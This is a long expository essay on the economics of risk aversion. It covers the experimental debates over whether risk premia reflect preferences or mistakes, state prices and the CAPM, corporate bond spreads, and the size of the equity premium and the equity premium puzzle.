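Even if estimates of risk aversion carried over from one choice to the next, it would still be unclear what they measured. Bernoulli attributed risk aversion to the declining value of extra money. This explanation isn't circular, because the value of extra money also affects choices that involve no risk, such as how much to save for a lean year.

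The difficulty is measuring that value without gambles. *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Yonatan Aumann, 2016) does so with choices between sure outcomes. (This is not the Aumann of the riskiness index.) Suppose a person would be equally happy to spend $100,000 in each of two years, or $50,000 in one and $200,000 in the other. If the values of the two years add up, and money is worth the same in both, then going from $50,000 to $100,000 matters as much to this person as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Enough choices like this give a complete scale of value.

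The next step is to find out whether the person dislikes risk for any further reason. Suppose one coin flip decides what they can spend in both years, and they can choose between two arrangements:

- Heads brings $150,000 this year and $50,000 next year, and tails brings the reverse.
- Heads brings $150,000 in both years, and tails brings $50,000 in both.

Each year has the same even chance of being good or bad under either arrangement. Someone who is cautious only because extra money is worth less to them the more they have is therefore indifferent between the two, although they might pay $13,400 to avoid a flip that affected just one year. Someone who prefers the first arrangement, where a good year always makes up for a bad one, also dislikes risk itself. Aumann proves that this preference for hedging corresponds exactly to the part of the utility curve that the declining value of extra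 money does not explain.

The same scale helps with a problem in the definition of risk aversion. A person who prefers an office at 40°F to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F is accepting less than the average of 45°F, but calling this risk aversion would be odd, because nothing makes degrees the right unit. Dollars may be no better if each one matters less than the last. The method's drawback is that it assumes people's preferences about one year don't depend on what happens in the other. Aumann admits this is a strong assumption, since eating Chinese food today may affect what someone wants tomorrow.

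Bernoulli's view also can't explain caution about small bets, because the value of money would have to decline implausibly fast. Many economists avoid the issue by treating utility as only a summary of preferences. Their best argument is that anyone whose choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can be described by a utility function, whatever the person is thinking. On this view, calling someone risk-averse predicts their choices without explaining them, just as calling sugar soluble predicts that it will dissolve without explaining how. But the label is then only as good as its predictions, and the insurance studies suggest that a single utility function often fails to predict a person's next choice.

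Some philosophers think that people can reasonably care about risk itself. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that expected utility theory confuses two different reasons for refusing a gamble. Imagine two people with $100,000 who would both pay $25,000 to avoid the coin flip. The first has a relative risk aversion of 2. The second values every dollar equally but cares more about the worst outcome than about a chance of something better. In Buchak's theory, such a person might start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability:

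$50,000 + ¼ × $100,000 = $75,000.

The two would act differently if the stake were only $500. The first would pay $2.50 to avoid the flip, and the second would pay $250. Buchak's theory is mathematically the same as rank-dependent utility, but she regards the weights as a reasonable view of how to pursue one's goals, not as a misjudgment of the odds. Her best argument is that a gamble has features no single outcome has, such as how bad its worst outcome is and how widely its outcomes are spread, and that it isn't irrational to care about them.

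One reply is that this attitude is expensive if it applies to each gamble separately. Someone who pays $250 to avoid each of a hundred $500 flips gives up $25,000. If they had accepted all the flips, the chance of losing that much would have been less than one in a million. If they instead treated the hundred flips as a single gamble, they would pay only about $2,800 to avoid them all, or $28 per flip. Buchak's theory, like loss aversion, therefore explains strong caution about small risks only if people consider them one at a time.

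H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley raise a different objection in *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2019). Buchak's theory separates a person's attitude to risk from what they want, but disliking risk seems to be part of what a person wants. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore let the utility function cover chances as well as outcomes, so that a 50% chance of some good can be worth less than half as much as the good itself. This fits the way people talk about security, but it risks bringing the circularity back. If people can value chances in any way, every refusal will fit some utility function. The theory explains a choice only if the person values the same chances the same way next time.

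### Preferences and mistakes

All these views assume that people's choices reflect what they want. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this assumption by taking the risk out of gambles. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average amount per box, here $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at less than $22.50 seems to want a risk premium when there is no risk.

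In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued twelve lotteries and their mirrors. With lotteries, they overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones, and did the reverse with losses, as prospect theory predicts. With mirrors, this pattern was about 97% as strong, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more from expected value in the direction of prospect theory with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed the pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to value.

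In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute the experiment's results to its confusing design. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

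Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A mirror with $25 in 10 of its 100 boxes is worth $2.50, and most of the answers on a scale from $0 to $25 are higher than that. Someone who answers at random will therefore probably overvalue it. For the same reason, they will probably undervalue a mirror worth $22.50.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea argues that the result depends on using medians. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, average valuations of mirrors were biased in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of all deviations went that way. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained. He adds that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as participants worked through them, so an early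 error may reflect low effort more than lasting confusion.

The averages are inconclusive because careless answers can distort them. Suppose that four-fifths of participants value the $2.50 mirror correctly and the rest answer at random, with an average of $12.50. The overall average is then $4.50, although most people made no mistake. Random answers would also produce more deviations in the direction prospect theory predicts than in the opposite direction. Oprea could reply that careless answers are mistakes too, and that they also affect lotteries. But unless participants in ordinary experiments are about as careless as his were, his results don't show how much of the usual pattern comes from mistakes. The rates of incoherent answers suggest that the two groups are not equally careless.

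New experiments provide better evidence than another analysis of the same data. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports several, with more than 4,000 participants in total. In the risky choices, participants could take a sure amount or a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 more than the gamble's expected value in half the choices and $1 less in the other half, so a risk-neutral person would take the sure amount half the time. In the riskless versions, the alternative was also a sure amount, but participants had to calculate it.

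| Condition | Took the sure amount, risky choices | Took the stated amount, riskless choices |
|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Format like Oprea's, with reminders that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Format like Oprea's, participants with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

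When participants understood that a choice involved no risk, their apparent risk aversion almost disappeared. Risk aversion remained strong in the risky choices. There, participants who made no comprehension errors were slightly more risk-averse than the others, which is hard to explain if errors are merely a sign that someone takes shortcuts everywhere. Errors in the practice questions also predicted later misunderstandings, even though participants had received corrections. These results suggest that many people in Oprea's experiment treated the riskless choices, called mirrors, as lotteries, as Banki and colleagues suspected.

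The risky choices may still have included mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues also asked participants to fill in the chances and payments for each option. Those who answered correctly took the sure amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made an error, so misreading the gamble did not cause the caution. But when the researchers applied this check to the riskless choices, where one answer is clearly right, it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices, and it probably misses more when there is risk.

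They also asked how confident people were in their choices. Participants who reported less than 50% confidence took the sure amount 43% of the time, compared with 78% for the rest. If low confidence is a sign of error, taking the risk was the mistake. Bernheim and colleagues doubt this reading, because the most common reason participants gave for low confidence was that they could not know what they would receive.

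Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated this part of the study with 206 people and added a question. In 74% of the answers that gave unpredictable payment as the main reason, participants said that it made the best choice harder to identify. Enke and Graeber suggest that a cautious choice may be a response to not knowing which option one would prefer, rather than a mistake or an unusual taste. If so, a risk premium could partly reflect how hard a gamble is to judge, and it might shrink with practice or advice even if the person's wealth and the odds stayed the same.

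Whether a mistake can count as risk aversion depends on what "preference" means. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Oprea uses the word only for what is really good for a person, while economists usually use it for whatever people choose, which can be irrational. Wakker adds that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that probability weighting and loss aversion were rational or limited to risk, so finding them in riskless choices would support prospect theory. An insurer can predict demand from the fact that customers treat a 2% chance as 8%, even if it doesn't know why they do. An adviser has to know why, because a customer who merely overestimates the risk would want less insurance after learning the true odds.

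## Which risks a market pays people to bear

A person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would give up $13,400 to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses $50,000. Someone who buys the same gamble in a financial market may earn no premium for it, because the market premium depends on when an asset pays. Investors demand a high expected return from an asset that does badly when people are already poor, and may accept less than the risk-free rate from one that does well at such times.

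### An economy with two states

Suppose that next year the economy will be in one of two equally likely states. In the good state everyone consumes $120, and in the bad state $80. Everyone has logarithmic utility, and the risk-free rate is zero.

With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 1/80 to utility in the bad state and 1/120 in the good one, so people will pay 1.5 times as much today for a dollar that arrives only in the bad state as for one that arrives only in the good state. A dollar that arrives in both states must cost $1 today, because the risk-free rate is zero. Today's price is therefore $0.60 for a dollar in the bad state and $0.40 for a dollar in the good state.

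These two prices are enough to value any asset. A share that pays $120 in the good state and $80 in the bad one costs 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 80, or $96. It pays $100 on average, so its expected return is 4.2%. The table compares it with a hedge, which pays the same amounts in the opposite states, and a ticket that pays $120 or $80 depending on an unrelated coin flip.

| Asset | Pays in the good state | Pays in the bad state | Price | Expected return |
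|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | $120 | $80 | $96 | 4.2% |
| Hedge | $80 | $120 | $104 | −3.8% |
| Ticket | $120 or $80 | $120 or $80 | $100 | 0% |

All three have an expected payoff of $100 and a standard deviation of $20, so variance cannot explain why their prices differ. Buyers of the hedge accept an expected loss because it pays most when they need money most. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, calls insurance an extreme example of this, because the check arrives when the owner's house has burned down. Mehra (2003), in *The Equity Premium*, compares an asset that pays in good times to a five-course dinner after a heavy lunch.

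The same prices apply to a claim that pays either $150,000 or $50,000. The claim is worth $86,600 to a person with logarithmic utility and no other wealth. In this economy it would sell for $100,000 if the payoff depended on a coin toss unrelated to the economy, $90,000 if it paid more in the good state, and $110,000 if it paid more in the bad state. Such a person who owned the claim would therefore be better off selling it, even if it paid more in the good state.

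Risk aversion determines how large these differences are. With a relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, a dollar in the bad state is worth 2.25 times as much as one in the good state, and the share's expected return is 8.3%. If everyone were risk-neutral, all three assets would cost $100. But pricing by states doesn't depend on expected utility. *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* (Dybvig and Ross, 2003) presents the theorem that a positive, linear pricing rule exists whenever prices leave no room for arbitrage, which is a profit without cost or risk. It is therefore possible to infer from market prices that a dollar is worth more in one state than another, but not why.

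### Covariance with consumption

The general rule follows from the consumption Euler equation, which economists also use to estimate γ. If R is an asset's return, r the risk-free rate and c the investor's consumption next year, its general form is

E(u′(c) × (R − r)) = 0.

This is the investor's first-order condition for the best mix of assets. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. (It is the average product of their deviations from their expected values.) The condition therefore becomes

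E(R) − r = −cov(u′(c), R) ÷ E(u′(c)).

The left side is the return premium. It is positive if the asset tends to do badly when an extra dollar is worth most.

With power utility, u′(c) is proportional to g^(−γ), where g is next year's consumption divided by this year's. If consumption changes only a little, g^(−γ) is approximately 1 − γ(g − 1). Its covariance with R is then about −γ times the covariance of g with R, and its average is about 1. This gives

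return premium ≈ γ × cov(R, g).

In the two-state economy, suppose that people value next year's utility as much as this year's. The risk-free rate is then zero only if they consume $96 today. Consumption and the value of the share will both rise by 25% or fall by 16.7%. Each is 20.8 percentage points from its average in either state, so their covariance is 0.208², or 0.043. The rule gives a premium of 4.3% for the share and −4.0% for the hedge, while the exact premiums are 4.2% and −3.8%. Mehra shows that the rule is exact if consumption growth and returns are jointly lognormal and both are measured in logarithms.

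Variance is missing from the rule because each investor can hold a small amount of each asset. Cochrane shows this by calculating how a small purchase changes the variance of consumption, which is 400 in this economy. Adding a hundredth of the share raises it to 408.04, and adding a hundredth of the hedge lowers it to 392.04. Adding a hundredth of the ticket raises it only to 400.04, because the effect of an unrelated risk grows with the square of the amount held. If the ticket cost less than $100, every investor would want some and would bid up the price until the premium was gone.

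This argument holds only if the ticket is small compared with the economy. Suppose instead that everyone's consumption also rose or fell by $20 with the coin, so that it could be as high as $140 or as low as $60. The ticket would then pay more when people were richer, and it would sell for about $95.70, with an expected return of 4.5%.

### Diversifiable and undiversifiable risk

Holding many assets removes a risk like the ticket's but not one that affects all assets at once. Suppose every company's shares have a standard deviation of 40% and the correlation between any two is 0.25. (Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1.) An investor who divides their money equally among the companies has the following risk.

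| Number of companies | Standard deviation of the portfolio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 10 | 22.8% |
| 100 | 20.3% |
| No limit | 20.0% |

The first ten companies remove most of the diversifiable risk. Only the 20% that diversification cannot remove can earn a premium. Perold (2004) writes in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model* that a risk an investor can diversify away "is, in a very real way, not a risk at all". That is true only for people who do diversify. An employee with all their savings in one company's shares bears the full 40%, and the market pays them nothing extra for the part they could have diversified away.

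Even very large portfolios keep a lot of risk that diversification can't remove. Liberty Street Economics' *The Global Credit Cycle in Corporate Bond Returns* (2026) examines a portfolio of over 10,000 corporate bonds from many industries and regions. In 37% of months between 1998 and 2024, more than 80% of the bonds moved in the same direction. If each bond had independently been equally likely to rise or fall, this would practically never have happened.

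People also bear risks they can neither sell nor insure, such as losing a job. The economist Paron notes that studies give conflicting answers on whether these risks affect market premiums. One reason may be that the effect depends on whether the risks get worse in bad times. Suppose that in both states of the two-state economy, half of the people, at random, consume 25% more than average and the rest 25% less. A dollar in the bad state is still worth 1.5 times as much as one in the good state, and the share's premium does not change. But if people differ only in the bad state, where half consume $100 and half $60, the ratio rises to 1.6 and the premium to 4.8%.

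### The capital asset pricing model

To apply the covariance rule, an analyst needs to know how people's consumption varies. The capital asset pricing model (CAPM) uses the return on their wealth instead. William Sharpe, Jack Treynor, John Lintner and Jan Mossin developed the model in the early 1960s.

Suppose that investors put all their wealth into the market portfolio, which contains every risky asset in proportion to its total value, and spend the proceeds a year later. Their consumption then rises and falls with the market's return, R_M, so the rule becomes

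E(R) − r ≈ γ × cov(R, R_M).

It also applies to the market portfolio itself, whose covariance with R_M is simply its variance:

E(R_M) − r ≈ γ × var(R_M).

This is the condition under which the portfolio share rule tells investors to put exactly 100% of their wealth into the market. Dividing the first equation by the second removes γ and gives the CAPM:

E(R) − r = β × (E(R_M) − r), where β = cov(R, R_M) ÷ var(R_M).

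An asset's beta, β, measures how strongly its return responds to the market's. If beta is 1.5, the asset tends to return an extra 1.5% when the market returns an extra 1%. In the two-state economy, the share is the market portfolio and the hedge has a beta of −0.92. Multiplying this by the share's premium of 4.2% gives the hedge a premium of −3.8%, the same as before.

Beta also equals an asset's correlation with the market times the asset's standard deviation, divided by the market's standard deviation. Suppose the market has a standard deviation of 18% and a return premium of 5%, and the risk-free rate is 4%.

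| | Drug company | Car maker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 40% | 25% |
| Correlation with the market | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Beta | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Return premium | 3.3% | 6.25% |
| Expected return | 7.3% | 10.25% |

The drug company's shares are much more volatile but have the lower premium, because most of their price changes come from events unrelated to the market, such as the results of drug trials. If investors expect each company's share to be worth $110 in a year, they will pay about $102.50 for the drug company's and $99.80 for the car maker's.

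*The Capital Asset Pricing Model* (Fama and French, 2004) sets out the model's assumptions. Investors are risk-averse and care only about the mean and variance of their return over a single period. They all agree on the probabilities of different returns, and those probabilities are correct. They can also borrow and lend any amount at the same risk-free rate. Under these assumptions, everyone wants the same mix of risky assets, and more cautious investors combine it with more of the risk-free asset. Since somebody has to own every asset, the mix that everyone wants must be the market portfolio.

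Nobody can borrow without limit at the risk-free rate. In 1972 Fischer Black showed that the capital asset pricing model could instead assume unlimited short selling, which means selling borrowed assets. In his version, a higher beta still brings a higher expected return, but an asset with a beta of zero can have an expected return above the risk-free rate. Unlimited short selling is no more realistic, but Fama and French argue that the way to judge such a model is to test it.

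### How the model has fared in tests

Fama and French tested the model on American shares from 1928 to 2003. Each December they estimated every share's beta from the previous two to five years, sorted the shares into ten portfolios by beta, and recorded the portfolios' returns over the next twelve months. They also examined ten portfolios sorted by book-to-market ratio, which is the accounting value of a company's equity divided by its stock market value.

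| Portfolio | Annual return the CAPM predicted | Actual annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest beta, 1928–2003 | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| Highest beta, 1928–2003 | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Lowest book-to-market ratio, 1963–2003 | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| Highest book-to-market ratio, 1963–2003 | 11.2% | 16.7% |

Shares with higher betas did return more, but the difference was less than half of what the model predicted. Black's version allows for this, but not for the results in the last two rows, where the portfolio with the higher return had the lower beta. The shares with the highest book-to-market ratio had a beta of 0.98 and would have needed one of 1.98 to fit the model. Small companies' shares have also returned more than their betas predict.

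These patterns could be accidents that researchers found by searching the same data many times. Fama and French think this is unlikely for book-to-market and similar ratios, because the same patterns appear in twelve major markets outside the United States. In 1977 Richard Roll argued that nobody had tested the CAPM, because nobody can measure the true market portfolio, which may include houses and people's ability to earn. Fama and French reply that adding bonds, real estate and consumer durables to the portfolio made little difference in an earlier study. They also point out that analysts who apply the model use the same stock indexes that fail the tests, so Roll's objection cannot justify the analysts' estimates.

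A better defense is that betas change. Suppose a share has a beta of 0.5 in years when the market premium is 2% and 1.5 in years when it is 10%. Its average beta is 1 and the average market premium is 6%, so a test that assumes a constant beta predicts a premium of 6%. The share's true average premium is 8%. *CAPM Over the Long Run* (Ang and Chen, 2005) allowed betas and the market premium to vary between 1926 and 2001, and found little evidence that a strategy based on book-to-market ratios earned more than the CAPM predicts. This weakens the case against the model, but it doesn't prove that the strategy earned no more than predicted.

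If the high returns are real, they could be rewards for risks other than market risk. Investors may care whether an asset does badly when they lose income from work or when investment opportunities get worse, as in a more general model that Robert Merton published in 1973. Fama and French's three-factor model adds two betas. One measures exposure to the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the other to the difference between companies with high and low book-to-market ratios. The model explains many of the returns that the CAPM misses, but not the tendency of stocks that have recently outperformed to keep outperforming for a few months.

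Behavioral economists respond that investors are too pessimistic about struggling companies and too optimistic about growing ones, so the high returns come from the correction of these mistakes. Fama and French prefer the explanation based on risk but accept that the tests cannot show which explanation is right, because judging whether a price is rational requires a model of what the premium should be. They also admit that they chose the two extra factors to capture known patterns in returns, not because a theory predicted them. Their explanation is therefore circular unless there is evidence of the risks besides the high returns.

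The factors came from shares, so bonds offer a useful check on them. Studies using data from 2002 onward had found that the factors that explain share returns do not explain differences in bond returns. *Pricing of Corporate Bonds* (Ghaderi, Plante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a database of bond prices going back to 1895 and finds that, in data from 1926 onward, the stock market, size and book-to-market factors all explain differences in bond returns.

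The covariance rule can still hold even though the CAPM fails, because it requires only that premiums depend on how much assets pay when an extra dollar is worth most. The CAPM's failures suggest either that a stock index is a poor indicator of those times or that investors misprice shares. In a survey of research on finance and the wider economy, Cochrane describes the challenge as finding the right measure of "bad times".

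### A bond's yield spread is not its premium

As in the earlier bond example, part of the yield spread (the promised return minus the risk-free rate) only covers expected losses from default. Suppose a one-year bond costs $100 and promises $107, with a 2% chance of paying only half. The average payment is 0.98 × 107 + 0.02 × 53.50, or $105.93. If the risk-free rate is 4%, the 3-point spread divides as follows.

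| Part of the spread | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expected loss from default | 1.1 |
| Return premium | 1.9 |
| Total spread | 3.0 |

Even the 1.9 points may not all be a reward for risk. *Explaining the Rate Spread on Corporate Bonds* (Elton, Gruber and colleagues, 1999) lists four reasons for the spread: expected default losses, state taxes, the difficulty of selling corporate bonds quickly, and a premium for risk. American states tax the interest on corporate bonds but not on Treasury bonds. In the example, a state tax of 5% would take about 0.35 points of the 7% interest, and investors would want compensation for that even if they were indifferent to risk.

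The part that does reward risk depends on when borrowers default. If defaults were unrelated to the state of the economy, investors could diversify the losses away and the risk premium would be zero. If all defaults came in the bad state of the two-state economy, the premium would be only about 0.2 points, because investors value a dollar in that state only 1.2 times as highly as a sure dollar, after allowing for probability. For a risk premium of 1.9 points, they would have to treat the 2% chance of default as if it were 5.6%. That would require defaults to come in much worse times, or investors to be much more risk-averse.

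Elton, Gruber and colleagues estimated the components of the spread on investment-grade bonds from 1987 to 1996. They calculated expected losses from historical default rates and the amounts lenders recovered, then allowed for taxes. The published version (2001) reports that expected default explained a surprisingly small fraction of the spread and state taxes a substantial part. The rest moved with the factors that economists use to explain premiums on shares, as it would if it compensated investors for risk they could not diversify away.

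Default losses vary so much over time that a few decades of data may be misleading. In the railroad crisis of 1873–1875, companies defaulted on 36% of the face value of all American corporate bonds, according to *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, which covers about 150 years. Over the whole period, spreads were roughly twice default losses, leaving an average premium of about 0.8 percentage points.

Researchers can also estimate the premium by comparing the returns that bondholders actually earned with those on Treasury bonds. Ghaderi, Plante and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing a Century of U.S. Corporate Bonds*, find a sizable premium for credit risk in their long sample, but not in recent decades. The estimated premium was higher than the average spread from 1947 to 1985 and well below it from 1986 to 2022, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. For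 a bond held to maturity, the expected premium cannot be higher than the spread, since default can only reduce what the bond pays. Actual returns can be higher or lower than investors expected because bond prices change unexpectedly.

Part of the recent shortfall may be a measurement error. Many companies can repay their bonds early and borrow again more cheaply when interest rates fall, so these bonds gain less from falling rates than long-term Treasury bonds do. Because rates fell for most of the period after 1982, comparing the two kinds of bond makes the reward for credit risk look too small.

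The premium also changes with the state of the economy. The median spread rose above 8% in the Great Depression and reached 6% in the financial crisis of 2008. Nikolai Roussanov, one of the researchers behind the bond database, told Knowledge at Wharton that spreads rise by more in such periods than later defaults justify, so people who buy then tend to earn higher returns. The Federal Reserve Board's *Updating the Recession Risk and the Excess Bond Premium* tracks these changes by splitting spreads into a part that reflects default risk and a remainder, the excess bond premium. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve reported that this remainder was below its historical median (quoted in the newsletter acemaxxanalytics, 2026), so investors were accepting less than usual for bearing credit risk.

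## How large the stock market's premium is, and whether risk aversion accounts for it

The capital asset pricing model relates the premium on one company's shares to the premium on the whole stock market, but it does not explain the size of the market's premium. Economists estimate the market's premium, called the equity premium, from past returns, current share prices, surveys and forecasts. Estimates published in 2026 range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 6. The average past premium is several times larger than a standard model with moderate risk aversion can explain.

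### What stocks have earned in the past

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that US stocks returned 6.6% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2025. Long-term government bonds returned 1.6%, and Treasury bills, which the government repays within a year, returned 0.5%. The equity premium was therefore 5.0 percentage points over bonds and 6.1 over bills. After inflation, a dollar grew to $3,296 in stocks, $7.50 in bonds and $1.80 in bills.

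Even 126 years of data leave the true premium uncertain. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the yearly figures divided by the square root of the number of years. The yearly premium has a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the standard error is 20 ÷ √126, or 1.8 points. A 95% interval around the premium over bills runs from about 2.6 to 9.6 points, and halving its width would take four times as many years of data. We can learn almost nothing from a single decade, because the standard error of its average is 6.3 points. In the data that Mehra and the economist Edward Prescott published in 1985, the US premium averaged 0.2% from 1929 to 1938 and 18.3% from 1949 to 1958.

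The returns above are compound returns, the steady yearly rates that would have produced the same final wealth. The arithmetic average, which is the simple average of yearly returns, is higher. If stocks return 23% in one year and −13% in the next, the arithmetic average is 5%, but $100 grows to only $107, a compound return of 3.4% a year. The gap is roughly half the variance. *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (Mehra and Prescott, 2003) points out that this is about 2 points when the standard deviation is 20%. The arithmetic average is the better guide to expected wealth if returns in different years are unrelated, while the compound average is the better guide to median wealth. Because a return premium is an expected value, a test of theory should use the arithmetic average.

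The size of the premium depends almost as much on the choice of country. In a 2021 forum talk collected in *Revisiting the Equity Risk Premium* (Siegel and McCaffrey, 2023), Elroy Dimson puts the compound premium over bills from 1900 to 2020 at 5.8% for the United States and 4.4% for the world, including the United States.

| Premium | Points a year |
|---|---|
| US stocks over bonds, compound, 1900–2025 | 5.0 |
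| US stocks over bills, compound, 1900–2025 | 6.1 |
| US stocks over bills, arithmetic, 1900–2025 | about 8 |
| World stocks over bonds, compound, 1900–2020 | 3.1 |
| World stocks over bills, compound, 1900–2020 | 4.4 |

An investor in 1900 could not have known that the American market would do so well, or that the Russian and Chinese markets would close and shareholders there would lose everything. Dimson's world figures include those losses. Dimson and colleagues also find that stocks beat both bonds and bills in all 21 countries with continuous records, so the premium is not just a result of American luck.

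The size of the premium also depends on the period measured. Mehra and Prescott calculate an arithmetic US premium of 3.9% for 1889–1933 and 8.9% for 1934–2000. About two-thirds of the increase came from lower returns on the safe asset. The estimated premium for 1802–1862 is zero, but the stock indexes used for that estimate cover only a few banks, an insurer and some railroads, and their compilers chose some of the companies with hindsight.

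Part of the past premium also came from a rise in share prices relative to earnings. Cliff Asness, an investment manager, estimates that this rise accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the 6.5% a year by which shares outperformed cash over about 70 years. Investors who expect the full 6.5% in future are assuming that share prices will keep rising faster than earnings.

A long historical average of the premium is the right figure to compare with a theory of what investors have earned, but it is a poor guide to what shares offer now. A crash lowers the average, even though buyers can then get the same companies for less.

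### Premiums implied by share prices

Damodaran, in *The Price of Risk*, therefore prefers to work backwards from current prices. His calculation for November 2013, in *Implied ERP in November 2013*, shows the method. The S&P 500 index of large American companies stood at 1,756.54. Over the previous year the companies had paid out 82.35, in the same units, through dividends and by buying back their own shares. Analysts expected growth of 5.59% a year for five years, and Damodaran assumed growth of 2.55% after that, equal to the Treasury bond yield. The expected return r is the discount rate that makes the value of all this cash equal to the index:

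1,756.54 = 86.96 ÷ (1 + r) + 91.82 ÷ (1 + r)² + … + 108.10 ÷ (1 + r)⁵ + the value of later cash.

The solution is 8.04%, and subtracting the bond yield gives a premium of 5.49%.

The result depends mostly on growth after the fifth year, which no analyst can forecast with much confidence. If growth is one percentage point lower in the first five years, the premium falls by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 points if growth is that much lower afterward.

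An implied premium reacts to bad news at once, unlike a historical average. Damodaran's estimate was 4.2% on September 12, 2008, and almost doubled over the next two months as share prices collapsed. It was 4.23% at the start of 2026, and rose only from 4.37% to 4.51% in the first half of March, when war in the Middle East pushed oil above $100 a barrel. Deep Store's *IMPLIED_ERP*, a copy of his monthly series, shows 4.36% for the start of May. Since September 2008, the series has ranged from 3.91% to 7.68%.

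Other estimates for 2026 are much lower. JPMorgan also solves for the discount rate that matches the index, but it subtracts the inflation-adjusted Treasury yield. Its September estimate was 2.1%, the lowest since 2002 (许, 2026, *美股风险溢价创2002年来新低*). Tully (2026), in *Historically, stocks have offered a big premium over bonds*, puts the extra expected return at less than 1 percentage point. Some analysts subtract a bond yield from the earnings yield, which is profit per share divided by share price. Damodaran points out that this works only if profits will not grow or if their growth adds no value.

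He also compared several estimates of the premium with the returns that followed. The implied premium had the strongest positive correlation with actual returns over the next five and ten years. The historical average did worst, because returns tended to be higher after it had fallen. No method predicted the following year's returns well, and errors remained large even over ten years.

The forum's speakers disagreed about a related measure, the price of the index divided by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. Asness found that since 1996 the measure had predicted ten-year returns better than past average returns had. But this period contains only about two and a half separate decades. Jeremy Siegel (not the editor of the collection) replied that the measure had shown the market as overvalued about 95% of the time for 40 years. Both can be right, because investors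 can lose money by selling shares on the basis of a forecast even if it is better than the alternatives.

An implied premium is most useful for valuing a company. An analyst who uses 4% when the market's premium is 6% will find most companies cheap, but only because the analyst values the whole market more highly than investors do.

### Surveys and forecasts

The 2021 forum followed others in 2001 and 2011. At all three, most of the experts' estimates of the premium over the next ten years were between 3% and 5%. Actual results varied far more, with share prices falling by 1.1% a year after inflation in the decade after the first forum and rising by about 11% a year in the decade after the second. Brett Hammond and Martin Leibowitz, who introduce Siegel and McCaffrey's collection, suggest that 4% may be popular partly because it suits the plans of pension funds and other institutions.

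The consensus has hardly changed since. CFA Institute's *The Equity Risk Premium* puts most current estimates at 3% to 5% a year over bonds, as a compound average. But a single firm's forecasts can change quickly. In 2025 the fund manager Vanguard forecast that US stocks would return 2.8% to 4.8% a year over ten years and US bonds 4.3% to 5.3%, a negative premium at the midpoints. In its latest forecast, stocks return 1.2 percentage points more than bonds, according to Morningstar's *Is the equity risk premium dead?*.

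Surveys show what experts expect and what institutions are likely to plan for. They are weak evidence about what stocks will earn, and they do not measure the premium investors require.

### The equity premium puzzle

The covariance rule implies that the premium investors require should depend on how badly stocks do when people consume less. Total consumption varies little from year to year, so the premium should be small. Mehra and Prescott calculated how small in a 1985 article.

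"The Equity Premium: A Puzzle" (Mehra and Prescott, 1985) uses a model in which one household with power utility stands in for everyone, and one share entitles its owner to everything the economy produces. Each year consumption either grows by 5.4% or shrinks by 1.8%, which matches the average growth of 1.8% and the standard deviation of 3.6% in American data for 1889–1978. Mehra and Prescott tried every relative risk aversion (γ) up to 10 and every degree of impatience, and kept the combinations that gave a risk-free rate between 0% and 4% after inflation. The largest premium these produced was 0.35%. The actual premium over the same years was 6.18%, with a standard error of 1.76 points, and the actual risk-free rate was 0.8%.

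Mehra's 2003 article uses a simpler version, in which the premium is roughly γ times the variance of consumption growth, or 0.125 percentage points for each unit of γ. The table's figures come from this version, for people who value next year's utility at 0.99 times this year's.

| γ | Risk-free rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 1.4% |
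| 20 | 11.0% | 2.8% |
| Actual, 1889–1978 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

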